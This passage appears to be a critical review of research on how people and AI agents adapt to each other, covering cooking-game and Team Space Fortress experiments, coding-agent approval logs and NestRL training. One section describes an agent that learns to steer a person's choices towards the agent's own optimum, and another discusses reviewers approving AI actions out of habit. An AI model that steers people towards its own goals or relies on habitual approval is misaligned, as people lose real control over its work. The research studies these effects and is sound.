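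The questionnaire used a scale from 1 ("most in the adaptive game") to 7 ("most in the rigid game"), with 4 meaning no difference.

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Mental demand of the whole task | 3.10 |
| Mental demand of choosing actions | 3.05 |
| Mental demand of predicting the agent | 3.30 |
| Time pressure | 3.25 |
| Frustration and stress | 3.35 |
| Efficiency at the task | 3.95 |
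| Efficiency at cooperating | 4.40 |
| Efficiency at predicting the agent | 4.65 |

All the averages lie within one point of the midpoint of 4, and the answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.1. In t-tests on these published figures, only the averages for the first two questions and the one on time pressure differ from 4 at the 5 percent level, and none does after a correction for asking eight questions. The average of 3.95 for efficiency at the task means that people, on average, saw no difference, although Bhambri and colleagues write that they felt more efficient in the rigid game.

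People also rated their frustration with each game separately, from 1 to 5. The averages were 0.3 to 0.55 points lower in the rigid game. Frustration with deciding on the next action fell the most, from 2.75 to 2.2, as would be expected when the game shows people what to do next. For understanding the agent's intentions, the average fell from 2.95 to 2.6, but the median rose from 2 to 2.5.

### Following a plan or preferring one

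Bhambri and colleagues take these results as evidence that people find it easier to keep to a fixed policy than to adapt. But the two games differed in several ways. In the rigid game, people had a plan, saw each step of it in red and knew that the agent would not change its own plan. Any one of these aids alone would probably have made them faster. The paper also doesn't report varying the order of the games. If everyone played the adaptive game first, they had more practice by the time they played the rigid one.

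The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about following instructions. It would be evidence about people's own fixed preferences only if they had chosen the plan themselves, and the paper is unclear about whether they did. The instructions mention both a plan that people are given and "your chosen policy", and the appendix refers to time spent selecting a policy before the game. A better test would let everyone choose a plan in advance, then pair half with an agent that fits their plan and half with one that doesn't, without highlighting anything for either group.

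The adaptive game gives better evidence of what people do when they have a choice. Half the participants used their own dispenser, even though they had read that they were expected to adapt. But each person made this choice only once, and someone who walks past a bowl may not have seen it.

It is also uncertain whether taking the agent's bowl made people fail. Among the 16 people whose choice is known, two of the six who used a passed bowl finished, as did all ten who got their own, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.008, Fisher's exact test). The other four people probably never got as far as serving soup, which requires a bowl. If they are counted as ignoring the agent's bowl, ten of 14 in that group finished, and the p-value rises to 0.16. If they were waiting at the counter for the agent, they were trying to adapt, and the case against adapting becomes stronger. People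 also chose which bowl to use, and those who were confident with the controls may have gone straight to the dispenser.

### When both partners can adapt

To find out how much human adaptation contributes to a team's results, researchers need some teams in which only the person can adapt. A series of experiments with the game Team Space Fortress included such teams. In the game, two players fly spaceships around a shielded fortress. The fortress fires at the first ship to come close, and its shield opens at the back while it fires. One player, the bait, draws the fire so that the other, the shooter, can aim at the opening. The team's score is the number of times it destroys the fortress in one minute.

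The first experiment, reported in *Adaptation in Human-Autonomy Teamwork* (Sycara, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), used only human players. Each squad had two baits and two shooters, who exchanged partners halfway through. If scores depended only on individual skill, a bait who did two points better than the other bait with one shooter would also do two points better with the other shooter. This was roughly true in some squads, but in others the score depended on who played with whom. Online judges rated how similarly each player moved with different partners. The players who changed most after the exchange tended to be in better teams, though this may be partly because skilled players find it easier to change.

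In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, Li, Ni and colleagues built a library of 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies. They trained some with different rewards, wrote some as rules and trained others to imitate people. They then had the policies play in pairs and recorded each pair's average score.

Their adaptive agent uses this library in two steps. It first finds the library policy π that best matches the person's recent play, by calculating

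(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

over the last T moments of the game, where aₜ is what the person did in state sₜ. Suppose policy A gives the person's last three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and policy B gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The averages are −0.34 for A and −1.11 for B, so the agent treats the person as a player of type A. It then looks up which partner scored best with A and plays that policy itself. Because only recent play counts, the agent can follow a person who changes. But it always settles on some policy in the library, even if none of them resembles the person.

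Li and colleagues first tested whether the library could predict how well people would score. They recruited 104 people online and obtained usable data from 54, who each played with five agents that never changed. People scored higher the more they played like the agent's best partner in the library. The correlation was 0.83 for human shooters (about 70 percent of the variation in their scores) and 0.64 for human baits. Part of this may be skill, because some library policies did well with nearly every partner, and playing like one of them would help anyone.

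The second experiment recruited 134 people, and 71 provided usable data. They played 15 one-minute games with one of three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Does the agent adapt? | Can the person adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: one random library policy throughout | No | Yes |
| Random: a new random policy in every game | No | Hardly, because it keeps changing |
| Adaptive: a policy chosen to suit the person's last game | Yes | Yes |

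When people played as shooters, teams with the adaptive agent scored 42 percent more than teams with the random one over the last ten games (p = 0.008), but not significantly more than teams with the fixed agent (p = 0.12). Teams with the adaptive agent were ahead of both in games 6 to 8, but people playing with a fixed agent then caught up by adapting on their own.

When people played as baits, the three kinds of agent led to similar scores (p = 0.52). The adaptive agent classified nearly all of them as the same type, so it chose the same shooter policy about 90 percent of the time and hardly adapted to anyone.

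Teams with the fixed agent did better than teams with the random one, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that people adapted, but they report no significance test for the difference. They also excluded nearly half the participants, partly for low scores, and may have excluded people who tried to adapt and failed. The adaptive agent may have done better than the random one because it used generally stronger policies, rather than because it matched each person. In a published extract from the table of pairs, one bait policy averaged 5.9 points across the shooters, compared with 4.9 for all pairs. An agent that used this policy with everyone might have done as well as one that tried to match each person.

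*Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (Flathmann and McNeese, 2022) reports a 60-person experiment in which people kept adapting to their AI teammates even when those teammates changed. Flathmann and McNeese argue that designers should make use of this ability. People do seem willing to adapt, but a design that relies on this leaves the work of adapting to them. Team Space Fortress scores don't measure how tiring it was to catch up with a badly matched partner.

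### What adapting looks like

Score changes also don't show what people do when they adapt. In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021), van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues made this easier to see by putting a robot on a leash. Eighteen students each crossed a field with it four times. They started each round with 60 points, lost one per second and gained 10 for every hidden object they collected. Only the robot had information about where the objects were, and only the person could see the best route to the goal.

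An experimenter steered the robot by fixed rules. When the leash was tight, the robot followed the person. When it was loose, the robot followed a set route or headed for the nearest object. The tension in the leash therefore indicated whether the person was leading or following.

From the videos, van Zoelen and colleagues identified 34 kinds of interaction, which they sorted into four groups.

| Group | Number | Example |
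|---|---|---|
| Stable situation | 10 | The person speeds ahead and drags the robot along |
| Sudden adaptation | 17 | The person changes direction, which loosens the leash and frees the robot |
| Gradual adaptation | 5 | The robot leads a little more as time goes on |
| Active negotiation | 2 | The person pulls the robot one way, waits for it to move, then follows it |

The bounded-memory model in the previous section covers only some of these behaviors. Its single switching probability doesn't capture a person who loosens their grip over several rounds, or one who pulls and then waits to see what happens.

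Some of the catalogued changes were responses to the task rather than to the robot. People often reconsidered who should lead when they heard the sound of a collected object or came close to the goal. Others reconsidered because the robot pulled on the leash or wandered off the route. Only the changes prompted by the robot are adaptation to it, although the two kinds can look alike on video.

People shared the lead in very different ways. Judging by the leash, six of the 18 led nearly all the time, and another six led at first but followed more in later rounds. The remaining six showed four other patterns. Those who learned to follow scored better than those who always led, but each group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. People rated the collaboration as more fluent as the rounds went on, and those who led more tended to find the robot less cooperative.

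The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* lists this study as an example of two-way adaptation. However, the robot followed the same rules in every round, so it reacted to people but did not learn about them, and any lasting change was in the people. Since everyone worked with the same robot, the study cannot separate adaptation to that robot from ordinary practice at the task.

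### The same score from a different team

A team's score can stay the same while the division of work between the partners changes. Suppose a team delivers six soups in its first round, one by the person and five by the agent, and six in its last round, three by each. The score hasn't changed, but the person now makes three times as many deliveries.

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) analysed 23 people who each played 20 rounds in the Cramped Room kitchen with the same self-play agent. Team scores did not change significantly over the rounds, but people delivered a growing share of the soups themselves. Among 18 pairs of human players, by contrast, scores rose steadily.

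McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people in both groups were learning, but that their improvement didn't show up in the score because the agent could do most of the task alone. The agent's policy was fixed, so if it delivered fewer soups later on, that was because people had created different situations for it, for example by reaching the finished soup first. People may have discovered which job the agent left open, but they may also have just got quicker with the keys or liked delivering soup better than fetching onions. A second group that met a new agent halfway through would help separate these explanations.

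If delivering more soups took more effort, these people were working harder for the same result. McDonald and Gonzalez show no workload data, and they present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, not as a finding about psychology. Still, anyone looking only at the score would have concluded that nothing had changed in 20 rounds.

### Counting useful hand-overs

Besides looking at a team's score, researchers can count useful hand-overs, as Biswas and colleagues do with a measure they call constructive interdependence. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before a player can do it, and its effects. Two actions by different players are interdependent if an effect of the first is a precondition of the second. The pair is constructive if the object handed over also contributes to the goal and doesn't just go back and forth. An object goes back and forth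 if the giver later gets it back in the same state, or if the receiver previously had it in that state.

An onion passed across the counter shows how the count works.

| Action | What has to be true first | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts down an onion | The agent has an onion and the counter is empty | There is an onion on the counter |
| The person picks it up | There is an onion on the counter | The person has the onion |
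| The person puts it in the pot | The person has the onion and the pot has room | The onion is in the soup |
| The person serves the soup | The soup is ready and in a dish | The team reaches its goal |

Different players take the first two actions, and the first makes the second possible, so they count as one constructive hand-over. The later actions also depend on one another, but the same person does them all. If the person had put the onion back and the agent had picked it up again, the hand-over would have been non-constructive. It would also not have counted if time had run out before the soup was served.

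Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Twenty-three of the 36 had never played Overcooked.

The correlation of 0.81 between hand-overs and score in Forced Coordination, mentioned in the opening section, is unsurprising given the kitchen's layout. One cook can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving counter, so every soup needs four hand-overs (three onions and a dish) and earns 20 points. That ratio alone predicts the average number of hand-overs for each of the four agents almost exactly.

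| Agent | Average score with people | Hand-overs at four per soup | Hand-overs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.87 | 11.37 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 44.10 | 8.82 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 60.55 | 12.11 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 35.34 | 7.07 | 7.06 |

Counting hand-overs in this kitchen is practically the same as counting soups. The measure adds information only in kitchens where players can also make soup alone, such as Counter Circuit. The correlation there was only 0.19, and teams with COLE scored 76 points, or nearly four soups, with an average of 1.9 constructive hand-overs.

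The agents there also ignored 70 to 98 percent of people's apparent offers, though people may not have meant all of them as offers. To remove this ambiguity, Biswas and colleagues also paired each agent with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to cook. HSP and FCP ignored all of these offers, COLE ignored 89 percent and MEP 76 percent. Ambiguous human behaviour therefore cannot fully explain why the agents ignored people's apparent offers.

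In a preliminary test, researchers added a bonus for constructive hand-overs to the training reward. Three of the agents learned to make more of these hand-overs without noticeably reducing their reward from the task itself. It is unclear whether people would welcome the extra onions, since a person who prefers to fetch their own might find such an agent a nuisance.

The count also leaves out some forms of adaptation, such as a person stepping aside to let the agent pass, because no object changes hands. If hand-overs become more frequent, the agent may have learned to pick up what the person puts down, or the person may have learned where the agent will look. Researchers still need to keep one partner's policy fixed, as in Team Space Fortress, to tell which one changed.

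### Months with a coding agent

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. The best records of how people adapt over months come from software developers who work with AI coding agents. The developer decides whether to approve each action and when to interrupt the agent, and the software logs both decisions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Blockchain News, new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

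Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it, so more interruptions are not a sign that experienced users trust the agent less. The figures may exaggerate how much individuals change, since people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic also points out that the default setting required people to approve each action, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the setting to suit preferences they already had.

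*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. They interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to or corrected its work after about 46 percent of their prompts. The interruption rate stayed stable over the months of the study, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent. This rate covers all users in a given month and doesn't follow individuals as they gain experience, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. The agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3 percent of turns, which left most of the steering to the developers.

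*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that people become less careful as they review more AI-written code. The study examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, mostly of code from early coding agents in the first half of 2025. It compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones and found that approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79 between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

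Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The AI-written submissions did not get shorter either. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more code but still inspect it as closely. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if people read every line. The agents' code may have improved, since all of them received updates during the study, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

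A fairer test, like the probe rounds described earlier, would plant the same mistake in an early and a late submission. If reviewers missed it more often in the late one, better code could not explain the difference.

High approval rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and suggests that approving them can become a habit. But careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. The announcement also says that on most plans the agent no longer asks for each permission by default. Later approval rates will therefore reflect the new setting as well as any change in users' trust.

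*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people check each request less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning developers to review many requests or few, then giving everyone the same harmful request near the end of the session.

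## Agents that learn alongside people who adapt

An agent that learns while its partner adapts collects data that depend on its own earlier choices. Suppose a person gets used to being passed bowls, so that the chance of them taking one is q = 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the share of recent rounds in which the agent passed a bowl. Passing is worthwhile when q is above 0.6, which happens when p is above 0.5.

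When an agent starts at p = 0.4, the person takes 54 percent of the bowls. The agent therefore passes fewer, the person takes a smaller share of them, and eventually the agent only fetches onions, for 6 points a round. When an agent starts at p = 0.6, the person takes 66 percent, so the agent passes more and eventually passes every time, for 9 points. Each agent's conclusion was reasonable given its own data, even though both worked with the same person. More rounds would not correct the first agent, because it no longer passes any bowls.

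### Three experiments with a bar on a screen

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied such loops with real people. They ran three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number m, which the agent chose and the person could not see. The agent could see h and had a cost of its own to keep low:

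person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

agent's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

Their interests were partly opposed, unlike those of two cooks who share a score. The formulas give the following costs at the relevant outcomes.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
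| Each correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Agent's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

At the Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person moves first and accounts for how the agent will respond.

How fast the agent responds determines which of the two a sensible person will reach. If the agent keeps m at −0.2, the person's best choice is h = m/3 − 2/15 = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the agent always moves immediately to its best reply, m = h, the person's choice sets both numbers. The person's cost is then 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The person therefore does better with a fast agent, because they can lead it.

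In the first experiment, the agent updated 60 times a second, each time closing a fraction α of the gap between m and h. At α = 0.003 it took about four seconds to close half the gap, and at α = 0.3 about a thirtieth of a second. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates. As the rate rose, people's typical actions moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. These actions did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate or from the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest.

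At those two extremes the agent wasn't really learning. At α = 0 it held its half of the Nash equilibrium throughout, and at α = 1 it copied the cursor, so people only had to find the lowest point of a fixed curve. At the rates in between, people did not behave like players who adjust by small steps downhill. Two such players would end at the Nash equilibrium whatever their speeds, as Chasnov and colleagues point out. A simulation came closer to people's behaviour when the simulated person tried a small move, waited for the agent's reply and only then judged whether the move had helped.

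### Steering someone who responds optimally

In the second experiment, the agent estimated how the person reacted to it. It played two trials that differed only by a constant added to m, and divided the resulting change in h by the change in m. It then chose the best rule for a partner who reacts that way, and repeated both steps ten times. This more elaborate learning helped the person at the agent's expense. Play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the outcome where each correctly predicts the other, but the final actions fell significantly short of it.

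The agent in the third experiment used the rule m = Lh and learned only the slope L. For any slope, the outcomes open to the person form a straight line through the agent's favourite point, h = m = 0. The person's best point on that line is

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75).

With L = 1 this gives 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium where the experiment started. With L = 5/11 it gives 0, so a person who does the best they can ends up at the agent's target.

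The agent knew neither this formula nor the person's cost, and it did not estimate the person's goal. It tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own cost under each, and moved L in the direction that lowered that cost. After ten such pairs, people's actions and the agent's cost were no longer significantly different from the agent's optimum. However, the p-values of 0.06 to 0.07 were close to the threshold, and the slope had not quite reached its predicted value.

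According to the formulas, the person's cost is 0.096 under steering, a fifth higher than when they lead a fast agent (0.080) but lower than at the Nash equilibrium (0.144). The method also worked from a different starting slope, with other cost functions and with a grid of nine targets.

Participants had no stake of their own in the outcome, because the experimenters assigned them a cost function and paid everyone $2 whatever they did. A cook who dislikes where a robot is leading the work can complain, refuse or switch it off, but none of these was possible with a cursor and a bar. In a team with a shared score, an agent that knows the goal has no reason to steer the person away from it. An agent that estimates the goal wrongly is the danger, because its target then differs from the person's, as in the third experiment.

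### What the person can see

People's responses also depend on what the screen shows them. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two displays. One was a circle whose size showed the person's current cost. The other was a small map of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what the cost would be at nearby positions if the agent's action stayed the same. Thirty people used each display in the version of the game where both players controlled two numbers.

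Faster agents moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium with both displays, but outcomes were generally closer to Nash with the map. The map was accurate for the present moment but left out the agent's reaction. People who followed it towards the lighter dots were acting as if the agent would stay still, which is how players reach a Nash equilibrium. When the agent reacted quickly, the colour under the cursor changed in ways the map had not shown, and Isa and colleagues suggest that people then relied on the map less.

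Part of the difference may be technical. The program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the agent made one adjustment per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, then at the same nominal rate it adapted 2.5 times more slowly with the map. This alone would move outcomes towards the Nash equilibrium.

### Reading preferences from behaviour the agent has shaped

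The people in Chasnov and colleagues' experiments had the same cost function throughout, yet the theory predicts that their cursor will settle at −0.2, 0.2 or 0 depending on the agent. An agent that treated the resting position as the person's preference would infer three different preferences, all wrong, since the true one is 0.1. The agent described earlier made the same mistake when it took giving way for a preference, but here the mistake can occur without anyone being polite.

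The agent's own steering could also seem to confirm the mistake. An agent might guess the person's favourite outcome, use the third algorithm to steer them towards it, and count their arrival as evidence for the guess. But in the variation with nine targets, people's actions moved towards whichever target the experimenters had given the agent, so their arrival would have supported any of the nine guesses.

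An agent can avoid this by including its own rule in the inference. If it knows that it was playing m = h, it can conclude only that a person who settles at 0.2 has found their best point on that line. Other rules give the person other lines to choose from, and each choice further constrains what their cost function can be. Kleine Büning and colleagues used the same principle when their agent changed the maze to learn a hidden reward. An agent can learn from its influence over the person as long as it varies that influence and keeps track of it.

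Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, use this kind of influence to find what the person wants. The two players share a cost that only the person can see. The agent keeps an estimate of the best pair of actions and improves it with two kinds of trial:

1. The agent holds m at its current estimate. The person moves h to the best position, which becomes the new estimate for h.
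2. The agent ties m to h, so that moving the cursor also moves m. The value of m where the person settles becomes the new estimate for m.

Suppose the best values are h = 0 and m = 0, and the agent has h right but believes m should be 0.6. In the second trial it plays m = 0.6 + h. The person's cost is ½h² + ½m², so their best choice is h = −0.3, which moves h away from its best value but lowers m to 0.3. The agent adopts 0.3 as its new estimate of the best m, and the error halves again in the next round.

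The estimates approached the true optimum in all four versions of the experiment, one with 80 people and three with 20 each. The main limitation, which Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenters assigned the cost. The method also relies on people pulling, so the estimate would stay at 0.6 if someone left the cursor at 0 because they had not noticed the link or did not want to drag the agent around.

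### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

These algorithms work because people respond to each rule within seconds and in a predictable way. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask what a learner can guarantee without assuming this about its partner. Their learner knows the payoffs of a repeated game but not how its partner adapts. It succeeds if its long-run average payoff is at least as high as the best single action would have earned if played from the start.

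One of their examples can be set in a kitchen. The team earns 2 points if both cooks make onion soup or both make tomato soup, 0 if they make different soups, and 1 if the partner does something safe alone. One type of partner makes onion soup until the agent first makes tomato soup, then works alone forever. Another type does the reverse. With either type, an agent that starts with the right soup can earn 2 points a round. But the agent must choose its first soup without knowing the partner's type, and the wrong choice makes the partner work alone from then on. The best average the agent can guarantee is 1.5 points a round, by choosing its first soup at random.

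Few people are that unforgiving, so Loftin and Oliehoek next exclude such partners. They require that if the agent sticks to one action from now on, its average payoff settles at the same value whatever happened before. The agent can then recover from any mistake, but recovery can take longer the longer it has been playing. For example, a partner might prepare for whichever soup the agent has made most often. After 100 rounds of onion soup, the agent has to make tomato soup 101 times before this partner switches, and after 1,000 rounds it has to do so 1,001 times.

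Even with this restriction, they prove that for every learning algorithm there is a partner with whom it falls short. The proof uses a game in which both players choose one of N options and earn 1 point if they match. The average shortfall can come as close as one likes to

½ × ((N − 2)/N)²,

which is 0.06 points a round for three options and 0.32 for ten.

The partner in the proof keeps increasing the time the learner must stick to an action before it can see the action's true value. A learner that eventually settles on one action may choose the wrong one because it never tried the best one for long enough, while a learner that keeps exploring may never stay with the best action long enough to benefit.

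The theorem shows that, for any given learner, a partner can be constructed to exploit its weakness. It does not describe one partner who defeats every learner, and a person in a kitchen has neither the knowledge nor the motive to exploit a learner this way. Still, the theorem shows that any guarantee needs some assumption about how people adapt. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee of 63 percent, for example, requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes policy. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally towards the shared goal.

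### Training in levels

One can also assume that partners reason to a limited depth. A level-0 player follows a fixed plan, a level-1 player adapts to level-0 players, and a level-2 player expects its partner to adapt. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) turns this hierarchy into a training method.

Their kitchen has three possible salads. Each needs one ingredient from either side of a divider that the cooks cannot cross, so the task requires cooperation. The pair has 40 time steps to deliver any one salad and plays five episodes in a row. Training has three stages:

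1. The researchers write three level-0 partners by hand. Each always makes the same salad.
2. They train level-1 agents with all three. These agents have to work out which salad the partner is making and help with it.
3. They freeze ten level-1 agents and train the level-2 agent with them. It doesn't know which of the ten it has been paired with.

The level-2 agent has a recurrent network that summarises the play so far and passes the summary to the policy. In theory, an agent at this level should keep explicit beliefs about its partner's beliefs, but computing them is intractable, so the network has to learn a substitute from experience.

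Biswas and colleagues then tested agents with ten level-1 partners that had not appeared in training. They also applied nested training to five other designs, which differ in how they represent a partner.

| Design | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| PACE | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Generalist | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| LIAM | 0.50 | 0.70 |
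| LILI | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LIAMX | 0.35 | 0.92 |

Nested training improved every design, so the benefit comes from the choice of training partners and not from NestRL's network. After nested training, three of the other designs scored higher than NestRL's own, though PACE was only one point higher. However, each design faced level-1 partners of its own kind, so comparisons within a design (along a row) are more reliable than comparisons between designs (down a column).

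The results also held in a second game, where two players have to stand beside the same piece of fruit and pick it at the same moment. NestRL succeeded in 86 percent of episodes with unseen adaptive partners, compared with 58 percent for the best agent trained on fixed partners. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the method, reported a wider gap in the salad kitchen, 0.90 against 0.575, with eight test partners. LIAM scored 0 in that version and 0.50 in the later one, which suggests baseline scores depend a lot on the set-up.

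### Leading and probing

Agents trained only with fixed partners succeeded about 95 percent of the time with such partners. They did much worse with adaptive partners because they had learned to follow. Level-1 agents chose a salad after their level-0 partner in 85.5 percent of episodes. When two followers meet, each may wait for the other to choose.

The level-2 agent learned to commit to a salad before its partner, and did so in 79.6 percent of episodes. In 84 percent of the episodes it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad. These episodes succeeded more often than the others (88.7 against 83.1 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The comparison excludes episodes in which neither the agent nor its partner put a salad ingredient on the plate. Going first should help most by preventing those failures, so the test could easily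 have missed its benefit.

In a harder version, the kitchen offers six salads and each partner can make only two of them. Here NestRL succeeded in 77 percent of episodes, compared with 28 to 41 percent for the other designs after training with fixed partners. The level-2 agent picked up one ingredient and held it before putting anything on the plate. A partner who could use that ingredient fetched a suitable ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for a partner who could not.

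Biswas and colleagues interpret this as probing, meaning that the agent tests what its partner can do and acts on the response. The agent does seem to explore, since it also tried different kinds of ingredient with a partner that never moved. But probing rarely led to success after a wrong first ingredient. The agent switched to a usable one 61 percent of the time and succeeded in 21 percent of those cases. It never succeeded without switching, so it succeeded in only about 13 percent of these episodes overall. The agent's first ingredient was right in 87 percent of all episodes, probably in part because it remembered the partner from earlier ones, and most of its successes came from these episodes. Memory could also explain some of the difference in reaction times, because partners had a record of earlier episodes too.

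An agent can lead without special training. Biswas and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-6.1, which chose among ready-made actions such as "chop" and "deliver" without practising the task first. It succeeded in 89 percent of episodes when partners could make every salad, compared with 82 percent for NestRL. When partners could make only two, it succeeded in 33 percent of episodes, with the rate rising from 16 percent in the first episode with a partner to 46 percent in the fifth.

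Sriraman and colleagues also train an agent on followers who know only some of the conventions, but they include fixed partners in the final stage. Their agent probes what its partner can do and steers the team towards the most valuable convention they share. They tested it only with small sets of conventions and leave open whether the method works with many overlapping ones.

### What the theorem assumes

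Agents that learn together often develop private signals, such as a pause that only their training partner understands. In the salad kitchen, agents trained in pairs always succeeded with their own partner and only 18.75 percent of the time with others. NestRL's success fell by just 13.5 points between familiar and unfamiliar partners. Biswas and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why nested training avoids private signals. It makes three assumptions:

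- The level-0 partners use no private signals.
- At each level, the learner finds the policy with the highest average score against at least two lower-level partners, and some single policy is optimal with all of them.
- The lower-level partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

The proof uses the second assumption, which implies that the learner's policy is a best response to every partner in its training set. A private signalling convention, by definition, fails with anyone who does not share it. The level-0 partners use no private signals, so a policy that works perfectly with them cannot depend on any. The same argument applies at each higher level.

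The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is hard to satisfy. An agent that doesn't know its partner usually loses some reward while it learns what the partner is like. No policy is optimal with both of the unforgiving soup makers in Loftin and Oliehoek's example, or with both people in the opening section, whom the agent cannot tell apart before the third passed bowl. The assumption therefore excludes many of the situations that make adaptive partners difficult. The definition of a private signal is also strict, because it excludes any signal that two unrelated partners happen to share.

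The frozen partners are a more practical safeguard. They cannot learn to understand a new signal, so the learner gains nothing by inventing one. But this prevents only one kind of failure and doesn't guarantee that the agent will work well with people.

### Test partners from the same mould

The unseen partners in the simulations were similar to the training partners. They had trained with the same three hand-written cooks, by the same method, but from different random starting points. An agent that has learned to lead one group of trained followers should therefore be able to lead another group like it.

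Biswas and colleagues made the test somewhat harder by choosing training and test partners that did badly when paired with each other. But this may not show that the two groups behave differently, because two followers with identical habits can also fail together when neither chooses a salad. A stronger test would include partners who insist on their first choice, take turns leading, or adapt only after several failures. The experiments on adaptability and on the robot with the leash showed that people differ in all these ways.

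In a study with real people, 25 participants each played two five-episode rounds with NestRL and two with PACE, which was trained on fixed partners. They delivered a salad in 79.6 percent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 percent with PACE (p = 0.024). The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 51 percentage points for the difference, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Participants also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 versus 2.56 on a seven-point scale).

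Deliveries increased over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but not with PACE. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to the agent adapting to the person, but the person could also be adapting to the agent. Someone whose partner takes the lead can learn which salad it tends to choose and follow more quickly next time. As with CooT, erasing the agent's memory after each episode would help separate the two explanations, since any remaining improvement would have to come from the person.

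The task also gave participants no reason to prefer one salad over another. Any of the three counted, as long as it contained the ingredient they had picked up, so they lost nothing when the agent chose first. A participant who did want tomato and carrot might go along with an agent that had already picked up lettuce, and the agent would still record a successful delivery. Biswas and colleagues list hidden goals of this kind as future work. One way to study them would be to tell each participant privately that one salad is worth more than the others, then count how often the team makes it.
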